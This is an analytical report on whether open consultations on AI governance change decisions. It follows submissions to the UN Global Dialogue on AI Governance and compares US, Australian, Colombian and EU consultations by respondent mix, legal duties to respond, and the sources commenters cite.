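# Do open consultations on international AI governance change what gets decided?

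## What a consultation is and what would count as influence

An open consultation is a public call for views on a policy question or a draft, which anyone may answer. The organiser is the body that issues the call and processes the answers, and a submission is a written answer (in US procedure, a comment). Governments use such calls to collect facts they lack and to let people object before a decision takes effect. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares calls on AI policy that Australia, Colombia and the United States ran in 2023 and 2024. The United Nations has run two calls on AI, one in 2025 on the design of a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance, and one in 2026 on the first of those meetings.

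Much of what international bodies produce on AI is soft law, meaning principles, recommendations and summaries that are not legally binding. Organisers tend to report that submissions "informed" these texts, which could mean anything from skimming a submission to rewriting a paragraph because of it. It therefore helps to begin with what happens to a submission after it arrives.

### The path of one submission

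In 2026 the UN invited written views on its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society in Geneva. Tim Davies of the group Connected by Data responded by asking for a "Citizens' Track", a standing arrangement through which citizens' assemblies and other public discussions around the world would feed into the Dialogue (Davies, 2026, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). This request is a good one to follow because it is specific and the UN had clearly not already agreed to it.

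States had settled a good deal about the meeting before the call for responses went out. Its rules come from UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which lists seven themes, from capacity-building to open-source software, and leaves two co-chairs to pick the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Respondents could tick up to four themes and then answer open questions about what would make the meeting a success, which voices were missing and what format would work. *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* (Bryson, 2026) reproduces the form, which limited each answer to 300 words. Joanna Bryson, an academic based in Germany, used one answer to propose treaties on sharing the revenue of global digital services. International bodies also responded, including the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly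 wealthy democracies, which pointed the UN to its catalogue of AI tools.

The portal closed on 30 April. According to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs had circulated a draft note well before then, grouping the discussion into four clusters. Davies had seen the published structure and limited his suggestions on format to ones that would fit it, so in this case the draft shaped the submission.

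The organiser then receives the submissions and decides whether to publish them. According to its *FAQ*, the UN received 1,532 unique submissions and put them online. Other organisers publish less. Australia published 447 of the 510 submissions it received in 2023 because the rest were confidential, and Aaronson and Moreno note that Canada withholds comments for privacy reasons. Publication is the first condition of traceability, which is how far an outsider can follow a point from a submission to the text it did or did not change.

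Someone then has to summarize the submissions. The International Telecommunication Union, one of the two UN agencies that coordinated the meeting, gave a short account in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments put capacity-building first, most other groups put safety first, and more than 500 submissions called for the process to continue beyond July. A tally like that records a request made by hundreds of people, but a new idea from one group, such as a Citizens' Track, gets through only if whoever sorts the submissions notices it and thinks it worth passing on.

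The 2026 meeting had no negotiated text to redraft, but the 2025 resolution did. Outsiders had their formal say on it early, before most of the drafting, as the timetable on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page shows. The submission form was open from 1 to 21 February 2025. A paper of possible elements came out a week after the form closed, and a first full draft (the "zero draft") on 19 March. Five readings of that draft followed, then four revisions, the last on 17 July. The final session listed for stakeholders was an information session on 2 April.

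The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The 2026 Dialogue ended less formally, with a summary that the UN describes as the co-chairs' own observations. Davies's proposal could still have an effect, because under the resolution the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, are to hold talks among governments "taking into account" the earlier summaries and contributions from other stakeholders. A submission can have its effect late, which is one more reason a quick check of the final text may miss it.

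Some organisers finish by publishing a reply. Australia's industry department issued an interim response about five months after its call closed, linking particular public concerns to particular measures. In its FAQ, the UN says only that submissions informed the agenda and deliberations. Davies had asked for a Citizens' Track that would go further, recording how public input had shaped the discussions and reporting back to the people who gave it.

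### Who decides, and who has to answer

The organiser of a consultation often lacks the power to decide. At the UN, officials and co-chairs gather submissions, but member states adopt the resolutions. At the OECD, staff can run a consultation, but member countries adopt recommendations through the Council. Contributors have to persuade first the people who summarise their submissions and then governments that may never read them. Within a country, an agency or ministry usually runs the consultation and makes the decision. So does a company that invites public comment on its model specification, a written statement of how its AI models should behave. Some developers call this document a constitution.

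US law imposes the strongest duty to consider comments, but only when agencies make rules. Under notice and comment, an agency must publish a proposed rule, take comments and consider them before the rule is final. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) requires the agency to issue a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", but does not explicitly require it to respond to comments. Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that courts added that duty. For decades judges treated an unanswered serious objection as a sign of arbitrary decision-making. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and described a duty to "consider and respond to significant comments" as part of the procedure itself.

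Whether an agency must answer a comment depends on whether the comment is "significant". Under the common formula, a comment is significant if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. Judges can still disagree about the same comment. Levin describes a conservation group's comment on a tax rule about donations of land rights. One appeals court held that the Treasury had answered it too cursorily, and another held that it was too vague to need an answer.

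A comment can matter under this system because a court can halt an agency's plan if the agency doesn't properly answer it. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal air-pollution plan that the Environmental Protection Agency had designed for twenty-three states. Legal disputes had cut that number to twelve, and industry commenters had objected that the smaller plan might no longer be worth its cost. The majority found that the agency had given no reasoned reply. Four dissenting justices argued that only one comment in a huge file had raised the point, ambiguously at best, and that the supposed error had probably made no difference to the agency's decision.

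This duty does not require an agency to agree with commenters. An agency can meet it by explaining why it is leaving the rule unchanged. Final rules rarely differ drastically from the proposals, according to *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide from the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI).

The duty also applies only when an agency proposes a rule, and courts enforce it by reviewing the final rule. It doesn't cover a request for information, in which an agency calls for views before proposing any rule. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made such a request in February 2024, about AI models whose developers release the trained parameters for download. The request led to a report to the White House, not a rule that a court could strike down for ignoring a comment. The Act also exempts general statements of policy and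 the foreign affairs functions of the United States, so it gives citizens no right to a reply about the position American diplomats take on AI principles.

No statute like the American one governs the UN's calls for contributions on international soft law, and no court reviews whether the co-chairs took those contributions "into account". Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcomed the breadth of the 2026 consultation but thought it unclear how far the suggestions would be put into practice. They wanted formal ways for civil society's evidence to shape the Dialogue's priorities, because at present senior state officials largely set its terms.

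### What organisers promise

If an organiser has no legal duty, it is fair to judge it by what it promised. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a practitioners' body, publishes the scale that officials and researchers most often use for this. The version in IAP2 (2022) has five levels, each with a goal and a promise to the public.

| Level | Goal | Promise to the public |
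|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced information about the problem and the options | Keep people informed |
| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | Listen, acknowledge concerns, and report how the input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout, so that officials understand and consider their concerns | Reflect those concerns directly in the options, and report how the input influenced the decision |
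| Collaborate | Work as partners on every part of the decision, including the choice of solution | Build people's advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | Carry out what the public decides |

Open consultations normally belong on the second row. Its promise to report how input influenced the decision assumes that it did. The core values that accompany the scale in the State of Oregon's *Spectrum of Public Participation* explicitly include a promise "that the public's contribution will influence the decision". An organiser who reads every submission carefully but changes nothing has kept the promise to listen and broken the promise of influence. The scale offers little help with such cases because, as Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* points out, it shows participation only at its best and leaves out how organisers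 break their promises.

Organisers can also promise more than their procedure delivers. In its FAQ, the UN defines inclusion partly as a chance for contributors "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". That is close to the promise in the third row, but the written submissions in the UN's process look like the second row.

Aaronson and Moreno found the same gap when they applied the scale to their three countries. They added two columns between "consult" and "involve", called "acknowledge" and "responsive", and scored all three governments as having met "acknowledge" but not "responsive". The scale may soon change. IAP2 (2026) surveyed practitioners on revised versions until June. *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by the consultancy JPW Communications, reports a proposal to stop counting "inform" as engagement.

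A mini-public is a different method, in which organisers choose a group by lot or quota to resemble a population, and its members learn about and discuss a question before giving their view. Davies cites a Global Citizens' Assembly on climate that drew 100 people by lot and gave them more than 40 hours of learning. A mini-public can fall anywhere from "consult" to "empower", depending on what the decider has agreed to do with its conclusions.

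### Four things people call influence

The weakest sign of influence is acknowledgement. In March 2024, the head of the US telecommunications agency told an audience in Washington that it had "listened to concerns" about open AI models, without saying what they were. Such a remark shows that the agency received comments.

Citation is firmer evidence of influence. In its interim response, Australia took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual, so someone evidently read those submissions. But officials can also cite a submission to reject it, or to support a conclusion they had already reached.

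A match is a request in a submission that also appears in the final text, for whatever reason. Matches are easy to count, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Bryson ticked "transparency, accountability, and human oversight" as a priority, and the meeting had a cluster with those words in its title. But the General Assembly had written the same theme into its resolution eight months before. The four clusters, as the UN set them out on its website, together covered all seven themes on the list, so every respondent who ticked anything got a match. The Citizens' Track is a much better test because it was not on the list.

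Strictly, a submission has influence if the decision would have been different without it. Only influence in this sense means that consultations change what governments and companies decide. It is also the hardest kind to show, because nobody can observe the decision that the same people would have made without the submission. Many respondents ask for the same thing, some of them also meet the officials in private, and the drafters may have wanted it all along. Counting matches between submissions and decisions will therefore generally overstate influence, and simple arithmetic can show by how much.

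Comparing the draft with the final text can also miss influence. Levin quotes a letter from American administrative lawyers who observed that agencies anticipate comments. If officials soften a proposal before publishing it because they know who will object, the final text may match the draft even though the objectors had an effect. A submission may also stop a change that someone else was pressing for, which wouldn't show in the wording either.

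Claims of influence often come from people with a stake in them. For example, Davies writes that classroom discussions with more than 1,000 students led to changes in British government standards for AI in schools, and his own organisation presents the project as its work. He may well be right, but an outsider would need the earlier standards and evidence of why officials changed them to confirm it.

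### Agenda, wording and decision

A submission might change the agenda (which questions come up at all), the wording of a text, or the decision itself, such as whether to create a new body and with what powers. The chance to influence each of these ends at a different time. States decided to set up the scientific panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, so no submission to the call the UN opened in February 2025 could have led to their creation. The panel's composition and working methods were still undecided.

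The resolution's wording changed between drafts. Revision 2, which the UN (2025) issued on 4 June, provided for a multidisciplinary panel that would produce "scientific assessments". In revision 3, which the UN (2025) issued on 24 June, the panel had "balanced geographic representation" and its assessments were to be "evidence-based". Both phrases stayed in the final resolution, and the first concerns who gets a seat on the panel. Anyone who had asked for geographic balance in February could claim a match. But the only event on the UN's timetable between the two drafts is an informal consultation on 11 June, nearly four months after the form closed, and the drafts don't record who wanted the change. A delegation may have asked for it independently or may have taken the idea from a submission, and the two texts alone don't show which.

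Other evidence can narrow the possibilities. Counts of respondents show who took part and whose views an organiser could have heard. Official records show what organisers did with the submissions and said about them. Drafts from before and after a consultation show what changed and when, and national case studies add the setting and any government reply. Statistical and text studies can test across many decisions whether final texts move towards what respondents asked for. Interviews and investigations can reveal officials' reasons and lobbying outside the open call. Experiments in which members of the public help write model specifications can show whether a developer's rules, and sometimes a model's behaviour, differ with public input.

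## Who responds and what evidence they bring

Few people answer open consultations on AI. The US request for comment on open AI models drew 326 submissions in 2024, about one for every million Americans. Colombia's call on its national AI roadmap drew 73 in the same year, between one and two per million people. Australia's 2023 discussion paper on responsible AI drew 510, about 19 per million.

Aaronson and Moreno sorted the respondents in these three countries by type. The table below compares their counts with those for three international consultations.

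| Consultation | Submissions | Who sent them |
|---|---|---|
| EU white paper on AI, 2020 | 1,215 | 406 citizens; 352 companies and business associations; 160 civil society groups and trade unions; 152 academic bodies; 73 public authorities; 72 others |
| Australia, 2023 | 510 (447 public) | Of the 447: 161 individuals; 106 firms; 66 universities and think tanks; 65 non-profits; 30 business associations; 5 government bodies; 14 others |
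| Colombia, 2024 | 73 | 42 from academia; 18 private sector; 8 public sector; 3 civil society; 1 individual; 1 mixed body |
| US open models, 2024 | 326 | 241 individuals; 30 firms; 25 universities and think tanks; 17 non-profits; 9 business associations; 4 others |
| UN advisory body on AI, 2024 | About 250 | About 150 organisations and 100 individuals |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | 1,532 | Civil society the largest group; more than half from Asia and Africa |

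The European consultation is the oldest of the six. The European Commission published its white paper on options for regulating AI in February 2020 and took responses until June. It proposed the AI Act the following year. The UN advisory body, a group of experts that the Secretary-General convened in October 2023, invited comments on its interim report while preparing the final one.

The figures for the 2026 Global Dialogue are the vaguest. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share, but they don't give a number for either. An account of the meeting on IT-Online, a South African technology news site, gives the total and the priorities of different groups, but not how many respondents were in each group. The UN did ask respondents for their stakeholder category and region on its form. The OECD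 (2026) answered "International Organisation" and "Global". There may be a problem with any regional breakdown, since some respondents, like the OECD, don't belong to a region.

The national categories are also hard to compare. Colombia's ministry designed its form for individuals and asked them for details such as sex, ethnicity and disability. All 73 respondents were people, and the table sorts them by the sector they work in, so the single "individual" in the Colombian row is not comparable with the 241 in the American one. The Colombian call did reach specialists, since 57.5% of respondents were academics and almost 80% claimed expertise in education, research and innovation.

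In the United States, individuals sent 74% of the submissions, but Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the respondents were mostly insiders with a stake in whether AI models are open or closed. "Individual" only means that the person wasn't writing for an organisation, so it could be a programmer who builds products on open models or a worried parent. How many there were of each is hard to tell, because 81 of the 241 individuals gave no name. Some of these anonymous respondents mentioned an occupation, such as "artist" or "systems engineer", and as a group they strongly favoured open-source AI.

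Australia's count has a different gap, because 63 of the 510 submissions were confidential and Aaronson and Moreno's table gives shares of only the 447 public ones. (Their text gives business associations 14.3% of the Australian total, but the 30 in the table come to 6.7%.) Firms sent 106 of the public submissions, or 24%. Their share of all 510 could be anywhere from 21%, if none of the confidential submissions came from firms, to 33%, if all of them did. Companies have obvious reasons to ask for confidentiality, so the higher end is plausible.

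The Australian government also consulted people at live events. It held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and eleven roundtables with 204 more, so total attendance exceeded the number of written submissions. It released no details of who attended. Three of the roundtables, with 64 participants in total, were ministerial, and a count of written submissions doesn't show who took part in them.

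### Measuring overrepresentation

To say that a group is overrepresented, one needs its share of respondents and its share of some reference population. Dividing the first by the second gives a simple measure:

representation ratio = share of respondents ÷ share of reference population

A ratio above 1 means overrepresentation, and a ratio below 1 means underrepresentation. The choice of reference population can determine whether the ratio is above or below 1.

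Whether Asia and Africa were overrepresented in submissions to the 2026 Global Dialogue can depend on whether the comparison is with their share of states or of people. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, lists 54 states in the UN's African group and 54 in its Asia-Pacific group. Together they make up 108 of the 193 member states, or 56%, but about 78% of the world's people live in Asia and Africa. If these regions sent 60% of the submissions, which fits the description "more than half", they were slightly overrepresented relative to states (60 ÷ 56 = 1.07) and clearly underrepresented relative to population (60 ÷ 78 = 0.77). Any share between 56% and 78% would make them overrepresented by the first measure and underrepresented by the second.

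One might also want the Dialogue to make up for earlier exclusion. The advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Of these, 92 (again 78%) were African or Asia-Pacific states. "More than half" improves on that record but may still fall well short of making up for it.

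Counting states can also make participation look more complete than it was. Delegations from 163 countries, or 84% of the UN's membership, came to Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Aneja and Gupta note that the United States was absent. It counts as only one of the 30 or so missing states, though several of the companies whose models the meeting was about are based there.

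The choice of unit matters as much as the reference population. The next table shows the share of firms in Australia and the United States, calculated in three ways. The first two rows use Aaronson and Moreno's counts. The third row assumes, for illustration, that each individual wrote two pages and that everyone else wrote ten.

| What one counts | Firms' share, Australia | Firms' share, US |
|---|---|---|
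| All public submissions | 106 of 447 (24%) | 30 of 326 (9%) |
| Submissions from anyone but individuals | 106 of 286 (37%) | 30 of 85 (35%) |
| Pages, under the assumed lengths | 1,060 of 3,182 (33%) | 300 of 1,332 (23%) |

Australian firms look far more dominant than American ones in the first row, but about equally dominant in the second. The two countries differ mainly in how many individuals responded, and a large number of individual submissions lowers firms' share even if the number of firms stays the same. The third row matters for officials who have to read everything. Under the assumed lengths, individuals would have sent 36% of Australia's submissions but only 10% of the pages.

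Comparing businesses with non-profits avoids some of these difficulties because it leaves out individuals. Businesses, including business associations, outnumbered non-profits by 136 to 65 in Australia and by 39 to 17 in the United States. In the EU's consultation, they outnumbered civil society groups and trade unions by 352 to 160. The categories don't match exactly, but all three ratios are a little over two to one, even though the consultations differed greatly in size and in the share of respondents who were individuals.

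Whether two to one is too much depends on what ratio one thinks is right. Any rich country has many more companies than charities, so the typical company is much less likely to respond than the typical charity, and on that measure businesses are underrepresented. Someone who thinks that commercial and public interests deserve equal space will consider businesses overrepresented. A business association may also send one submission for hundreds of members, so counting submissions can hide the number of companies behind a position. Statistics can't show which comparison is right, so anyone who claims that business dominates a consultation should at least say which one they are using.

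### Why some people answer and others don't

Aaronson and Moreno compare three countries that differ in many ways at once, so their cases can suggest why people respond but can't separate one cause from another. The most visible difference is how long each consultation stayed open. Colombia accepted submissions for eight days, from 29 January to 6 February 2024, while the United States allowed 36 days and Australia 64. Colombia and the United States each averaged about nine submissions a day and Australia about eight, though the American population is roughly thirteen times the Australian one. The similar rates may be a coincidence, but they fit the idea that each call reached a fairly small circle of people who follow AI policy, and that a longer window let more of them respond.

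The UN's 2026 call was open for about six weeks, from the co-chairs' letter of 18 March until the portal closed on 30 April. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from a research organisation that developing countries run jointly, responds to that letter. Six weeks is comfortable for an organisation with policy staff but short for a network of volunteers, who first have to hear about the call and then agree on a position.

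Hearing about a consultation is often harder than responding to it. Colombia's ministry announced its call on its website and on social media, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the social media post went up on 1 February, five days before the deadline. The ministry had released the draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Asked about publicity, the ministry told the researchers that it had used its official accounts on several platforms and had also invited state bodies. It had already consulted academics and industry leaders, so some of those best placed to comment were people it had heard from before.

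The American agency gave speeches at think tanks in Washington and published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It took questions by phone and also accepted responses by post. But Aaronson and Moreno found little evidence of outreach beyond these channels, and people who don't work in policy rarely read the Federal Register.

Australia made more effort, and its timing may also have helped. During the consultation, a royal commission published its report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to comment on AI. If so, the scandal, which the organisers could not control, explains part of the difference between 19 submissions per million people and one per million.

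Language further limits who responds. eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, a repost of the UN advisory body's 2024 call on the website of a UN-led trade partnership, includes an apology that the online form was available only in English because of limited time and resources. Foreign ministries and large companies can easily work in English, but a farmers' union in Senegal or a disability group in Peru might have to pay a translator to take part. An online form also requires an internet connection, which 2.2 billion people lack, according to the head of the International Telecommunication Union, as reported by IT-Online.

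In the same call, the UN warned that it would treat all online submissions as public. This makes submissions easier to trace but may deter people who fear their employer or government. When organisers in Australia offered privacy, about a fifth of respondents used it, 63 by keeping their submissions confidential and another 47 by publishing theirs without a name.

A long list of questions affects what people say as well as who responds. The American notice contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Aaronson and Moreno found that most respondents answered only a few of these and that some seemed confused by their number and detail. Many Colombian respondents also skipped questions, as did some Australians. A law firm or a large technology company can assign each question to a specialist, so the answers to question 40 probably come from a small and unusual group.

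The UN's form for the 2026 Dialogue was shorter but still demanding. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission by the civil society coalition Global Digital Justice Forum, answers question 12, on how governance gaps in the respondent's chosen themes were affecting their "country, region, or sector". That question is easy for a ministry or an international coalition to answer, but much harder for someone who wants to report what an automated system did to them. However, the form also limited answers to 300 words, which stopped large organisations from taking up more space than small ones. Counting words would therefore give nearly the same picture as counting submissions.

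People also respond more readily when they have something to gain. The UN's open call for members of its new scientific panel on AI received more than 2,600 applications for 40 seats. The call for views on the Dialogue, open to any person or organisation in the world, drew about a thousand fewer responses. Panel applicants knew that someone would get the seats, while respondents to the Dialogue had much less reason to believe that their 300 words would change anything.

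### What the comments cite

Counting respondents gives a two-line protest the same weight as a forty-page technical analysis. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) also examined respondents' evidence. They collected US federal calls for comment on AI, extracted the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenters.

The researchers began with 208 search results from the Federal Register and kept 40 dockets (each the public file of one consultation) from ten agencies. Each docket had to be closely related to AI and to have led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The 40 dockets held 13,698 comments, including 146 they obtained through a freedom of information request. The final analysis used 2,664 of the comments, fewer than one in five.

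Most of the loss came from excluding comments shorter than two pages, which the researchers did because earlier work had found that these seldom contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. The other 2,125 had no label for the type of commenter and were typically about a paragraph long. Further steps removed about 582 more, including files without readable text and copies of mass-campaign letters. In one pair of near-identical letters, an artist in the animation industry and a small-business owner objected to AI companies training on creative work.

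The two-page rule makes sense for a study of citations, since a one-paragraph comment rarely cites anything, but it greatly changes the mix of commenters. Before the filter, individuals had sent at least 61% of the comments. Afterwards, businesses were the largest group, with 709. If that number refers to comments (the paper doesn't give the unit), individuals can make up no more than 27% of what remained. Businesses lead the final sample because of the rule, so the sample doesn't show who takes part in US consultations on AI.

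The 2,664 comments in the sample came from 1,799 commenters, because many organisations commented more than once. Tran and colleagues had to merge different names for the same company. For example, they counted Google LLC, Google Inc. and its subsidiary DeepMind as one commenter. Otherwise, a company with many subsidiaries would look like several independent commenters.

The researchers used a language model to find citations and tested it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and about four in five of the items it extracted were correct. This accuracy is good enough for broad comparisons, as long as the errors don't fall mainly on one group. The team classified 26,540 cited sources. Just over half were websites, including news stories and company blogs, a fifth were research articles, slightly fewer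 were government documents, and only 6% were legal sources.

The researchers estimated how many sources each type of commenter cites in a comment of the same length, allowing for differences between dockets and for organisations that comment repeatedly. They estimate that a business comment of typical length cites about four sources. The table gives the ratios they found and the number of sources each ratio implies.

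| Commenter | Citations relative to business, at equal length | Implied sources in a typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The gaps between business and the other groups are too large to be due to chance. The differences among the top four groups aren't statistically reliable, so the fact that universities came first means little. Groups also tend to cite the kinds of sources they produce. Compared with businesses, universities cite research articles at about eight times the rate, government bodies cite official documents at more than three times the rate, and civil society groups cite more of every kind of source.

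Trade associations cite legal sources at about 3.3 times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at 2.3 times. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, the low figure for businesses understates the evidence that industry as a whole gives officials.

More than half of the 779 commenters the researchers checked for self-citation cited something from their own organisation at least once, and the type of commenter made no reliable difference. The researchers had expected businesses to promote their own work more than others do, because an earlier study of the food industry had found this. The 38 commenters who cited themselves most, the top 5%, made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55%), an average of 55 each. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities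 and six were trade associations.

Universities cited their own work most often, in 40% of their citations to research papers, against 16% for businesses. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, which doesn't fit these numbers. Businesses do stand out in their use of preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted. Preprints made up 75 of their 117 citations to their own research (64%), against 39% for universities. The business figure for preprints rests on few cases, and Tran and colleagues offer it only as a lead for further work. Preprints are common in every group and make up 42% of all citations to research, which is unsurprising because the field moves faster than journals publish.

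### Do firms win by supplying more information?

People often worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, a problem the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture". Companies know their own products and can pay experts to write about them, and regulators who can't check the material may come to rely on it. The worry seems especially strong for AI, because a handful of companies know far more about the leading models than any government does.

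For the argument to hold, companies must supply more information than others, officials must depend on it, and decisions must then move in the companies' direction. Tran and colleagues' findings count against the simplest version of the first step, in which companies overwhelm agencies with references. In their comments, companies cite fewer sources than every other kind of organisation, and the sources they do cite are mostly websites. The researchers point out that this fits poorly with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

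Equal length may be the wrong comparison, since companies may write more, and an official with too much to read cares about the total number of citations rather than the number per page. In the model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected number of citations by about 2.4, which is also the gap between businesses and universities at equal length. A company that wrote twice as much as a university would therefore be expected to cite about as many sources.

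The raw totals only partly support this reply. In the researchers' tally of cited research works, businesses account for 748 and trade associations for 443. Their combined total of 1,191 is about level with the 1,146 from universities and below the 1,302 from civil society groups, so for published research at least, industry didn't supply the most even in absolute terms.

A more serious problem is that citations poorly measure the information companies are supposed to have. When a developer tells an agency how much a proposed test would cost, or that its latest model can't technically meet a requirement, it is drawing on its own knowledge, so it has no paper to cite and outsiders can't check the claim. Citation counts miss this information, even though it is the kind that makes capture possible. Tran and colleagues write that businesses "do not supply more technical information", but their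 data support only the narrower claim that businesses don't cite more sources. They also mention a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations, both of which a company can provide without citing anything.

Citing many sources doesn't make a commenter neutral, either. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke between an "issue advocate", who uses evidence to narrow the options to a favoured one, and an "honest broker", who widens the range of options. They classify civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups draw on every type of source, and businesses as advocates. But a campaign group can cite fifty sources that all support the same position. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine what each citation was for, so the labels are guesswork.

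These results don't show whether comments influenced decisions. The study doesn't measure what agencies decided, partly because many of the dockets were requests for information that never led to a rule. It also includes only dockets that received a government response, so it can't compare consultations that officials took up with ones they ignored. Businesses' low citation rate could weaken their influence, if officials discount poorly sourced comments. It could also reflect influence they already have, if they see no need for citations because they have access to officials.

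Universities and civil society groups cite their sources carefully, but that doesn't show their references persuaded anyone either. In the air-pollution case *Ohio v. EPA*, the majority's test did not depend on how many sources supported the objection that the EPA had left unanswered.

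## UN records: what happened to the submissions

Nearly three years passed between the creation of the UN's expert body on AI and the 2026 meeting in Geneva. The experts proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, states agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Outsiders could send written views to the experts in 2024, to the drafters of the resolution in February 2025 and to the co-chairs of the Dialogue in spring 2026. Each call opened after the main options had already been written down.

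### The advisory body's two reports

The High-level Advisory Body on AI had 39 members from 33 countries. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the members wrote an interim report in under two months, spent five months consulting more than 2,000 people, and wrote the final report in under three months. People who answered the body's public call for comments were therefore reacting to a framework the members had already drafted.

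The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI kept much of the framework from its interim report of December 2023. It restated all five guiding principles, including that AI governance should be inclusive, serve the public interest and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The interim report had also described functions that should be performed internationally, such as scanning for new risks, without choosing who should perform them. The final report's main addition was to recommend institutions: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training and capacity-building, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

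It is hard to credit respondents with this change. The Secretary-General had asked the body for recommendations from the start, so it was already due to move from functions to institutions. In the executive summary, the members justify the scientific panel by citing precedents, chiefly the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the standards exchange by noting that standards bodies have no agreed definitions of words like "fairness" and "safety". They don't mention a submission in either case. The recommendation for a scientific panel matches any submission that asked for a climate-style panel on AI, but people had been proposing one well before the call opened.

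Other lines look more like something a particular respondent would want. For example, the members suggest that the panel work with research efforts at the OECD. The OECD has an interest in that, and in its 2026 contribution to the Dialogue it supported building on existing efforts. But the members included people from governments and companies, who would have known about the OECD's work without reading a submission.

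The final report acknowledges its consultations mostly by listing them. One annex lists the consultation events of 2024, and another lists the "deep dives", expert discussions of single topics. Two more give the responses to surveys on AI's risks and opportunities. No annex is devoted to the roughly 250 written submissions, which were a small part of the exercise, about one for every eight people the body says it consulted. The members also describe the report as a "majority consensus" that no member need endorse in full. An outsider therefore can't tell which members wanted a given sentence, let alone which respondent persuaded them. A list of the main comments with a short reply to each would have solved most of this problem.

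### From seven proposals to two

Resolution 79/325 set up two of the seven proposed institutions, the panel and the Dialogue. IISD traces both to the advisory body, which is right about the ideas, but the body published its final report in the same month that states adopted the Compact, after months of negotiation. Either the ideas reached negotiators earlier, through the interim report or through diplomats who followed both processes, or the two groups arrived at similar ideas separately. A written comment to the advisory body had very little time to influence its members and, through them, the states' text.

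Readers can at least compare the advisory body's recommendations with the institutions that now exist. The right-hand column of the table draws on Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a statement by the United Nations (2026), and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026).

| Matter | What the advisory body recommended | What states set up |
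|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the Dialogue | Twice a year, with one meeting leaning towards opportunities and the other towards risks | Once a year, for up to two days |
| AI incidents | Governments voluntarily share serious ones at the Dialogue | Not among the seven themes |
| The panel's output | A yearly report, quarterly digests, and special reports on emerging risks | A yearly report, with thematic briefs in between |
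| Staff | A new AI office in the UN Secretariat | A joint secretariat from four UN bodies for the Dialogue |
| Standards exchange | Yes | Not in the resolution |

Every difference in the table is a reduction, as one would expect, because the General Assembly adopted the text by consensus and any government that objects strongly enough can hold up such a text. After the last scheduled session for outsiders, in April 2025, a respondent's idea could get into the text only if one government proposed it and all the others accepted it.

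The Compact is also the likely source of the June 2025 revision that gave the panel "balanced geographic representation" and made its assessments "evidence-based". Both phrases were already in paragraph 56 of the Compact, which the same states had adopted nine months earlier. The simplest explanation is that some delegations insisted on returning to agreed language, as delegations often do. A submission could still have prompted one of those delegations, but the change can be explained without one.

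### When the themes of the Dialogue were fixed

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had to arrange the resolution's seven themes into a programme and asked for written views on how to do it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Consultations began, in person and online |
| 18 March | The co-chairs invited written views |
| 1 April | The co-chairs published a draft note with four clusters of themes and a programme |
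| 30 April | The portal's deadline |
| 6–7 July | The Dialogue met in Geneva |
| 8 September | The co-chairs released their summary |

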